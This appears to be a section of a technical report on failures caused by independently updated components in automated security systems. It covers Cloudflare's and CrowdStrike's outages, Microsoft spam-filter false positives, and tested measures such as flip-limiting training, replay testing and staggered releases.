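Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses. As a result, it detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly registered domains did not trigger. The outage also weakened part of the filter's response, because some automatic moves of messages failed. Email delivery continued, and Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers, but it did not say how many additional spam messages got through.

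In a later post, Cloudflare called the change that set off the outage an automatic update to its bot classifier. The original report, which is more precise, describes a change to the model's list of inputs and does not mention retraining. A component includes its input settings, so this was an update in the sense used here, but it was an unintended side effect of the new database permissions.

The Cloudflare outage is good evidence that separately changed parts around a learned model can make a whole network fluctuate and produce false verdicts. The fluctuations came from the file's rebuild schedule and the half-updated cluster, and they would have been the same if the model had never been retrained. The outage is therefore not a case of models retraining against each other. In the worked detection-response loop, each swing caused the next, but at Cloudflare a good file did not cause the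 bad file that followed it.

### The outage of 5 December

Less than three weeks later, a defensive measure caused another outage. Researchers had disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds the content of requests in memory to inspect it. To protect as many React customers as possible, the company began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount the firewall could hold, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

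During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size. They didn't need the tool at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to an old bug in the proxy's handling of disabled rules. The test tool used a rule that made the proxy run a second set of rules. Engineers had often used the emergency switch to disable other rules, but never one of this type. The proxy correctly skipped the second set, then tried to read its results anyway and crashed. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

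The December outage affected only customers who were on the old proxy and used a particular set of firewall rules. The old proxy crashed, while the new one handled the change correctly. In November, the new proxy had returned errors while the old one kept traffic moving, so an engineer who concluded then that the old version was safer would have been wrong in December.

The December outage did not centre on a learned model, but it shows how quickly the effects of a response to a new threat can spread through a system. The vulnerability led Cloudflare to increase a memory limit, which exposed a limitation in the test tool. Because of that limitation, Cloudflare used a switch in a way nobody had before. The outage did not change the vulnerability or lead Cloudflare to increase the limit again, so these events did not form a feedback loop.

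### CrowdStrike's missing input

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Two parts of its product, delivered on different schedules, had different limits on how many inputs a detection rule could use.

CrowdStrike installs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers. Each new version contains program code and learned detection models. Between releases, the company sends out smaller files of detection rules so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these rules are heuristics about suspicious behaviour, separate from the learned models. The case therefore concerns independently delivered parts of a detection system, not a model that learned something harmful.

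In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the rules used in testing, and the first few sets sent to customers, accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the sensor never tried to read it.

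The mismatch stayed harmless for about five months. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the twenty-first input. A checking program approved both because it was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

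The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for the last input, so adding more cases like them would not have helped. CrowdStrike did test each new sensor with the latest rule files during certification for Windows, but the sensor released in February was certified before the July rule file was written. The two formed a new combination, as the versions in the email service do after every update.

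Rushby would probably call this failure unexpected rather than emergent, since anyone who counted the inputs on both sides could have predicted it. The same is true of Cloudflare's feature file. Cloudflare later concluded that both of its outages involved code written as if its inputs would always be valid, and it has since changed how it releases such files. CrowdStrike's sensor had the same kind of flaw. Such mismatches are easier to find than entanglement between learned models, because a missing input crashes the program and a slightly shifted score does not.

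### False alarms in Microsoft's email filters

Two incidents at Microsoft are closer to the email example. In April 2025, a learned model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, marked genuine emails with links to Adobe's website as spam. Microsoft blamed the emails' similarity to messages used in spam attacks. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that the problem lasted two days but does not say whether a model update caused it.

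Microsoft's Defender product also wrongly flagged Adobe links. ANY.RUN, which operates a sandbox for suspicious files, then received sharply more submissions of these links. People uploaded more than a thousand Adobe documents containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and ANY.RUN made the analyses private to limit the leak. One vendor's false alarm thus led people to leak confidential data through another vendor's service. The report contains no evidence that the uploads then changed Microsoft's model, so this was also a one-way chain of effects.

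The second incident began on 5 February 2026 and lasted seven and a half days. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a service alert to customers, gives an updated rule for web addresses as the preliminary cause. The rule was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing but quarantined legitimate messages. *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a summary of the company's preliminary report, adds that the rule contained a logic error and flagged thousands of harmless addresses. Administrators received false warnings that someone had clicked a malicious link, and other bugs in Microsoft's security systems delayed the return to the old rule.

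Like the CrowdStrike rules, this was a heuristic and not a learned model, but such an error could still enter a model's training data. Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues* reports that Microsoft encouraged administrators to report false positives to help retrain its filters. The filters learn from a biased sample if administrators report only some of the mistakes, and retraining could make them too lenient towards similar messages if administrators report many at once. No source reports that either happened.

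### A search for a real oscillation

A short search of news and company reports up to early October 2026 found no documented case in which learned detection and automated response kept reacting to each other. The incident summaries on Cloudflare's blog contain no such case either. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, but some systems now have most of the parts such a loop would need.

Until recently, Cloudflare released its bot-detection models as fixed versions, months or years apart. On 31 August 2026, it launched Adaptive Intelligence, a model that retrains continuously on live traffic. Pope explains in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that new versions reach customers automatically. SiliconANGLE reports in *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) that Adaptive Intelligence also writes and discards its own blocking rules, but according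 to Pope this feature is still to come.

The signals that the engine collects include the results of challenges, the tests that websites use to check whether a visitor is human. The model scores a request, a customer's rule uses the score to decide whether to challenge the visitor, and the engine collects the result. If the scores shift, the rules challenge different visitors, and the next model may learn from different results. Cloudflare warns customers in its documentation that scores can shift as the model learns, and advises them to review their rules periodically. Customers who adjust their rules to the new scores may complete a feedback loop.

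Before a new version takes over, Cloudflare runs it alongside the current one without letting it affect any visitors, and rejects it if it would score real people worse. This should catch many bad updates, but it would be less likely to catch a feedback loop, because visitors and attackers can react only to the version in use.

Any such loop would probably be weak. A loop needs influence in both directions, but the model learns from more than a trillion requests a day, so one customer's rules have almost no influence on it. Many customers would have to react in the same way at about the same time, which could happen if many copied the suggested cut-off of 30. Pope also writes that the engine keeps a memory of past attacks after it retires the detections aimed at them. If the memory works as described, it could dampen swings by preventing each new version from reacting only to the latest traffic.

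### Why a loop might leave no record

A loop could escape notice because attackers also come and go. If a detector catches fewer attacks one month and more the next, its owner may assume that a campaign has paused and resumed. Cloudflare's engineers mistook an internal fault for an attack even though it produced a clear alternation that repeated within minutes. The incidents described here lasted between 25 minutes and seven and a half days, but with monthly retraining, a full cycle of the worked loop would take four months. Staff might treat a spate of false alarms and the missed attacks that follow two months later as unrelated problems.

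Missed attacks also attract less attention than outages. Users complain about an error page within minutes, but someone who receives an extra phishing message may never report it. Cloudflare disclosed the weaker spam detection of 18 November in a report about an outage that had disrupted much of the web. If the email filter had lost the same source of information on an ordinary day, Cloudflare might not have published a report.

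The way engineers usually investigate incidents also makes a loop harder to recognise. They look for the change that started the trouble, reverse it and name it as the root cause. This works well for a missing input or an oversized file. In a loop, every update may have passed its tests and fitted the latest data, so there may be no faulty change. Reversing the most recent update and freezing that component might even stop the swings, as freezing either component does in the worked loop, and the team would then conclude that the update had been the cause.

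An investigator might not have access to the records needed to distinguish a loop from a series of attacks. They would need to compare the dates of the detector's updates with the dates of changes in the response and check whether one regularly followed the other. Cloudflare knows when it updated its model, but each customer decides when and why to change its own rules.

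## Tests of preventive measures

Harmful interactions between models are hard to recognise after a release, so it makes sense to prevent them before or during it. Training that limits negative flips has the most experimental support of the preventive measures, and a model's owner can apply and test it without anyone else's help.

### Training that limits negative flips

Retraining can introduce many new errors even if the data and the type of model stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but on 10.4 per cent of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. Replacing either classifier with the other would therefore correct the errors on about 5.2 per cent of the pictures and introduce new errors on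 about as many.

An owner could avoid negative flips altogether by keeping the old model, but would then fix nothing. Ordinary distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, has a milder form of the same drawback, because the new model also learns the old mistakes. Positive-congruent training encourages imitation mainly where the old model was right. In its most effective form, focal distillation, each training example contributes

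prediction loss + λ × (α + β × c) × distance between the old and new outputs,

where c is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, for instance, moving away from the old output costs six times as much on an example that the old model got right as on one that it got wrong.

Yan and colleagues tested this by retraining an image classifier of the same type on the same data. The last two columns follow from the paper's error and flip rates:

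| Method | Error of new version | Negative flips | Old errors fixed | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 23.85% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% | 28.12% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% | 24.28% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips, but it also removed two thirds of the corrections. The method mostly made the new model a closer copy of the old one. Losing the corrections did little harm here, because neither the data nor the type of model had improved. It would matter more in an update meant to teach a detector about new attacks.

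An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained models. The ensembles had the fewest flips and the lowest error, but the old version had to be an ensemble too, and each ensemble used 187 million parameters instead of a single model's 12 million. Yan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for large-scale use.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, studied updates to BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They framed the update as finding the most accurate model whose negative flips stay below a set limit. A training algorithm cannot easily work with a count of flips, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count the same. They therefore replaced the limit with a penalty for moving away from the old model's probabilities, applied only to examples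 that the old model had got right and the new one was currently getting wrong.

| Update | Flips with ordinary training | Flips with distillation | Flips with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a model of the same size | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| To a larger model | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |

Distillation reduced flips by 31 and 36 per cent on average, and ensembles reduced them by 56 and 21 per cent. Both methods raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. The results varied by task, and distillation slightly increased flips on two of the seven tasks in the same-size update.

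Ensembles probably help because each model learns its own peculiar patterns, and averaging reduces their effect. Xie and colleagues got much of the same benefit while needing to run only one model after training. They trained 20 models and kept the one with the fewest flips relative to the other 19. On one task, this reduced flips in a same-size update from 4.30 to 2.79 per cent, slightly lower than with an ensemble.

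An average can also hide clusters of flips. In artificial tests that replaced words with synonyms, the old model passed every case, while larger models trained in the ordinary way failed 77 per cent on average. Distillation lowered the failure rate to 20 per cent, with wide variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues describe their methods as promising but "far from reaching regression-free".

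### Later tests, including malware

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) applies positive-congruent training to detectors that learn from a new batch of apps every three months. The table gives averages over the updates, with each version tested on current and past apps. A lost detection is malware that the previous version caught and the new one misses.

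| Data set | Training at each update | Lost detections | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | New apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% |
| ELSA | New apps, positive-congruent | 1.05% | 83.7% |
| ELSA | All apps so far | 1.16% | 87.1% |
| TESSERACT | New apps only | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| TESSERACT | New apps, positive-congruent | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| TESSERACT | All apps so far | 0.54% | 92.3% |

On ELSA, the method prevented two thirds of the lost detections while catching almost as much malware, and it reduced false alarms. On TESSERACT, it reduced lost detections by 1.2 points but caught 3.6 points less malware overall, which few security teams would accept. Training on all the apps so far worked best on TESSERACT and caught the most malware on both data sets. Ghiani and colleagues consider this impractical for companies that receive hundreds of thousands of new malware samples a day, but an owner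 with a smaller collection should probably try it first.

The method also depends on the labels. In these data sets, an app counted as harmless if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it. If every scanner and the old detector missed a malicious app, training would treat the old verdict as correct and protect it. In the example of two retrained detectors, a family of attacks is wrongly labelled harmless in the shared data, so the old detectors' correct alarms would count as mistakes and get no extra protection.

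Adding new classes makes negative flips more common, because a model has less room to separate each class from its neighbours. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the new classes an artificial bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which leaves the old classes with a wider margin. A second teacher model, trained normally on all classes, limits the loss of accuracy on the new ones. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.15 per cent with ordinary training to 7.24 per cent with the best form of positive-congruent training and 6.02 per cent with the new method. The version that reached 6.02 per cent raised the overall error from 32.9 to 34.1 per cent, but a variant with 6.09 per cent negative flips did not raise it.

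A company that rents or buys a model usually cannot retrain it this way. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies this situation in search systems and measures which queries get worse when an independently trained retriever replaces the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs that would predict which of a language model's answers an update will break, and found none that worked in general. A company can also keep the old model and choose between the two predictions case by case, but it then has to pay for both models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions this approach in its survey of the field.

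### Fewer flips in one model, more misses in the system

The system can get worse even if a component has no negative flips. Both versions of the attachment detector classified the harmless PDF correctly, but the update let a phishing message through. Focal distillation might have prevented this by keeping the PDF's score near its old value, though only by preserving the inaccuracy that the combiner depended on.

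If the service raises an alert whenever either detector fires, and neither update has any negative flips on harmful messages, the service is guaranteed to catch everything it caught before. Reducing the number of flips doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an ordinary update makes detector A miss 100 attacks it used to catch, ten of which detector B also misses. Flip-limiting training reduces A's loss to 40 attacks, but B misses 30 of these. The owner of A sees 60 per cent fewer flips, while the number of attacks the service newly misses triples.

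It would be more useful to protect the cases that the rest of the system depends on. Xie and colleagues suggest that users could supply a set of high-stakes examples for the training constraint, but this was the only option they did not test. For example, the owner of detector B could supply the attacks that B misses, so that A's training gives them extra weight. Owners would then have to share their detectors' weaknesses, and the list would be very useful to an attacker who obtained it.

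Attackers can also alter a message slightly to get it past a detector. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that positive-congruent training was not designed to preserve a model's resistance to such changes. A new version may catch every old attack in its original form and still be easier to evade with altered ones.

### Screening an upgrade

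*Governed Capability Evolution*, the study of repeated upgrades to robot-like agents, tested checks on the whole system. Before activating an upgrade to a simulated robot arm, software checked four things:

- whether the other software could still call the new version
- whether the existing safety rules covered everything it might do
- whether its behaviour had changed in undesirable ways
- whether the system could still recover if it failed.

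The paper uses the example of a gripping skill to show why a higher success rate is not enough. The skill succeeds more often because it uses 40 per cent more force and skips an alignment check. The force stays below the safety limit, so each action passes the safety rules. But the recovery procedure relied on the alignment check, so the system can no longer recover properly when a grip fails.

Screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones. The six it missed had only slight faults, such as a small rise in unusual behaviour. The paper says later stages caught them, either when the new version ran alongside the old one or when monitoring software checked it after activation. But it also gives a detection rate of 75 per cent for the full process, and it defines that rate to include faults caught later. If later stages had caught all six, the rate would be 100 per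 cent, so it is unclear whether they did.

After six rounds, the arm completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks if it accepted every upgrade, but only 67.4 per cent with the checks and 65.5 per cent with no upgrades. On these averages, the checked system kept about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading, though results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the gap.

The researchers designed the faults to violate the properties that the checks examine. They acknowledge that this may make the checks look more effective than they would be against unforeseen faults. The experiment is good evidence that the process can catch known kinds of fault, but not that it would catch kinds nobody had thought of.

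If a fault gets through, the owner may want to restore the old version. In the simulation this succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the researchers expect it to be harder on a physical robot. It can also fail in software if other components have adapted in the meantime. For example, if the mail-filtering team refits the combiner to the new attachment scores and the malware team then restores its old detector, the combiner will receive inflated scores that it was not fitted to.

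### Replay and parallel running

In a replay test, the owners run stored past cases through the complete system with the new component in place and compare the final decisions with the old ones. The email service would have found the phishing message with the PDF this way. Staff need to examine only the decisions that changed, which might be 30 out of 10,000 messages.

Rare failures take many cases to find. A replay needs about 3,000 attacks to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects one attack in 1,000. The email service receives 100 harmful messages a day, so it would need a month's mail. But it can replay only the messages it stored. If it refuses 90 of the 100 daily messages when the sender connects and keeps no copy, collecting 3,000 attacks takes ten months, by which time many of them will be out of date.

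Parallel running instead gives the new version the same live input as the old one and records its decisions, but only the old version acts. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, this found 40 per cent of the detected faults after isolated tests had missed them. These included all cases of a new version repeatedly retrying a failed action. The owner has to run two versions at once and store the results. As with Cloudflare's Adaptive Intelligence, parallel running cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the new version doesn't act.

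Both methods can also mislead if several owners test at the same time. In the example of two detectors retrained on shared labels, the joint miss rate depends on which versions run together:

| Detector A | Detector B | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1% |
| New | Old | 0.6% |
| Old | New | 0.6% |
| New | New | 5% |

Each owner could test the new detector in the complete system, with correct labels, and find a clear improvement. If both then released their updates, the service would miss five times as many attacks as before. Whole-system testing would fail here because neither owner would have tested the two updates together.

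### Testing combinations

The number of possible systems grows quickly with the number of components. If ten components each have an old and a new version, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Software testers often cover every pair of versions instead of every combination, because many faults depend on only two particular versions being used together. Ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of old and new, which gives 180 version pairs. Each test of a complete system covers 45 of them.

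Six tests are enough to cover all 180. In the first, every component runs its old version. Each component runs its new version in exactly three of the other five, and no two components share the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, one for each component. Any two components are both old in the first test. They are both new in at least one other, because any two sets of three tests chosen from five overlap. Since their sets differ, each is also new in at least one test where the other is old.

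This plan would catch the two retrained detectors, provided each test replays enough correctly labelled attacks. It could miss a fault that requires three particular versions, such as a blind spot that appears only after all three detectors in a group have learned the same error. Ten components with two versions each have 960 three-way combinations, and six tests can cover at most 720 of them. None of the six tests runs all ten new versions together, so owners who intend to release all ten should add a seventh test that does.

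Owners don't need to test combinations that will never run. If the email service's owners release one update at a time, each release creates one new combination, so their 108 updates in 13 weeks would need 108 tests. Gradual releases can require more tests because old and new versions run at the same time on different machines. With four components partway through their releases, up to 16 combinations may be in use.

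The checks in *Governed Capability Evolution* took about 7 milliseconds per upgrade in a simple simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in a more realistic one, but the system had only three families of components. The paper does not measure how the work of checking grows with the number of components, and it names the work needed to check many components as an open problem.

### Staggered and partial updates

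Releasing updates one at a time also solves the problem of simultaneous tests. Once detector A's update is in service, the owner of B tests against the new A and sees the joint miss rate rise from 0.6 to 5 per cent. If trouble appears after a release, only one recent change needs investigating.

The support for staggering updates is theoretical, and staggering slows releases considerably. The email service releases 108 updates in 13 weeks, or about one every 20 hours. If the owners watched each update for two days before releasing the next, they could release only 45 in that period, fewer than the link detector alone needs. Staggering also doesn't fix a feedback loop, as the worked example of the detection-response loop showed.

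Partial updates address the loop directly. Moving only halfway to the new best setting can make opposing reactions settle, but it cannot stop reactions that reinforce each other. For a model with millions of settings, an owner could make a partial update by blending the old and new versions. *RAGFlip* cites 2024 research by Schumann and colleagues, who used blending to reduce negative flips while keeping the new model's gains. They did not test whether blending calms a loop between a detector and a response.

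Half steps also slow the response to a new attack. If the best setting moves ten points and stays there, the detector is still five points short after the first update and 1.25 after the third. Three updates take three days for the link detector but nine months for the combiner.

### Diverse detectors

Detectors that use different data and methods are less likely to miss the same problem, so correlated errors limit the benefit of adding monitors less. The support for this comes from theory and from experiments with conventional software. The drawbacks include needing a second supplier and having more false alarms.

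Diversity can conflict with measures that keep a model stable. If the old and new versions in Yan and colleagues' experiment ran side by side as backups for each other, the last column of the table would be their joint error rate. Two single models would both be wrong on 23.85 per cent of pictures, and two ensembles on 24.28 per cent. Each ensemble's error rate was more than four percentage points lower than a single model's, but two ensembles would fail together slightly more often because ensembles trained on the same data are more alike than single models are. With focal distillation, the joint error rate would be 28.12 per cent.

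This matters a great deal if an owner trains a detector to imitate a competitor's verdicts, because a customer may then pay for a second detector that adds very little. A detector that imitates only its own previous version is of little concern, since the two normally don't serve as backups for each other.

### The cost of waiting

Most of these measures delay an update, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the update does. Suppose a new phishing campaign sends 100 messages a day, the current detector misses them all, and an update would catch 90 of them. Testing the update for three days would let through 270 messages that it would have caught. Suppose also that a faulty update would let through 20 other attacks a day for 30 days before anyone noticed, or 600 in total, and that testing would prevent this. Testing first is then better only if the chance that the update is faulty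 is above 45 per cent.

For a routine update that catches one more message a day, the same delay lets three more messages through, and testing is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.5 per cent. It therefore makes sense to release urgent protections quickly and test routine improvements for longer. Nobody has published the fault rates an owner would need to do this calculation with real figures. Owners may also be tempted to call too many updates urgent.

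### Cloudflare's changes

After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare slowed many of its own changes. It was already releasing new software in stages, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, beginning with those on free plans. But configuration changes, including the file that listed the bot model's inputs, reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes Snapstone, a new system that packages such changes, releases them gradually, monitors the effects and automatically reverses a change if something goes wrong. The company concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary.

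If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last good one. A detector with slightly old settings is usually much better than none, although its performance declines the longer the fault lasts. This protects against damaged or oversized files, which the software can recognise as faulty, but would not help against a file in the right format with bad contents.

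If no good file is available, the software has to let all traffic through or block it. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let it through because it considered weaker protection better than an outage. Other services may block traffic if letting it through would do more harm. A bank, for example, might prefer to close its login page for a few minutes. Letting traffic through also helps an attacker who can make the detector fail.

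A service that keeps letting traffic through during a failure also has to report a score that customers' rules can handle, unlike November's score of zero. Cloudflare's December 2025 plan called for letting traffic through with a "passable classification", but did not specify a score.

Cloudflare also reduced the dependencies that had slowed its recovery. During the November outage, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product for telling people from bots, which had also failed. The company has since set up backup access to 18 important internal services and practised using it in a drill with more than 200 staff. It also requires software to check that data from other services are in the expected state, a small step towards the specifications that learned models lack.

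All of this is Cloudflare's own account. The company states that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because the fault caused obvious errors, but Cloudflare reports no experiment that reproduced the fault.

Gradual release protects customers only from faults that the monitoring can detect. If a new detector misses a family of attacks without causing any errors, an automatic system that checks only for errors would complete the release. Owners could also regularly send known attacks through the live system and count how many it stops, but this would not reveal whether it misses attacks they don't yet know about.
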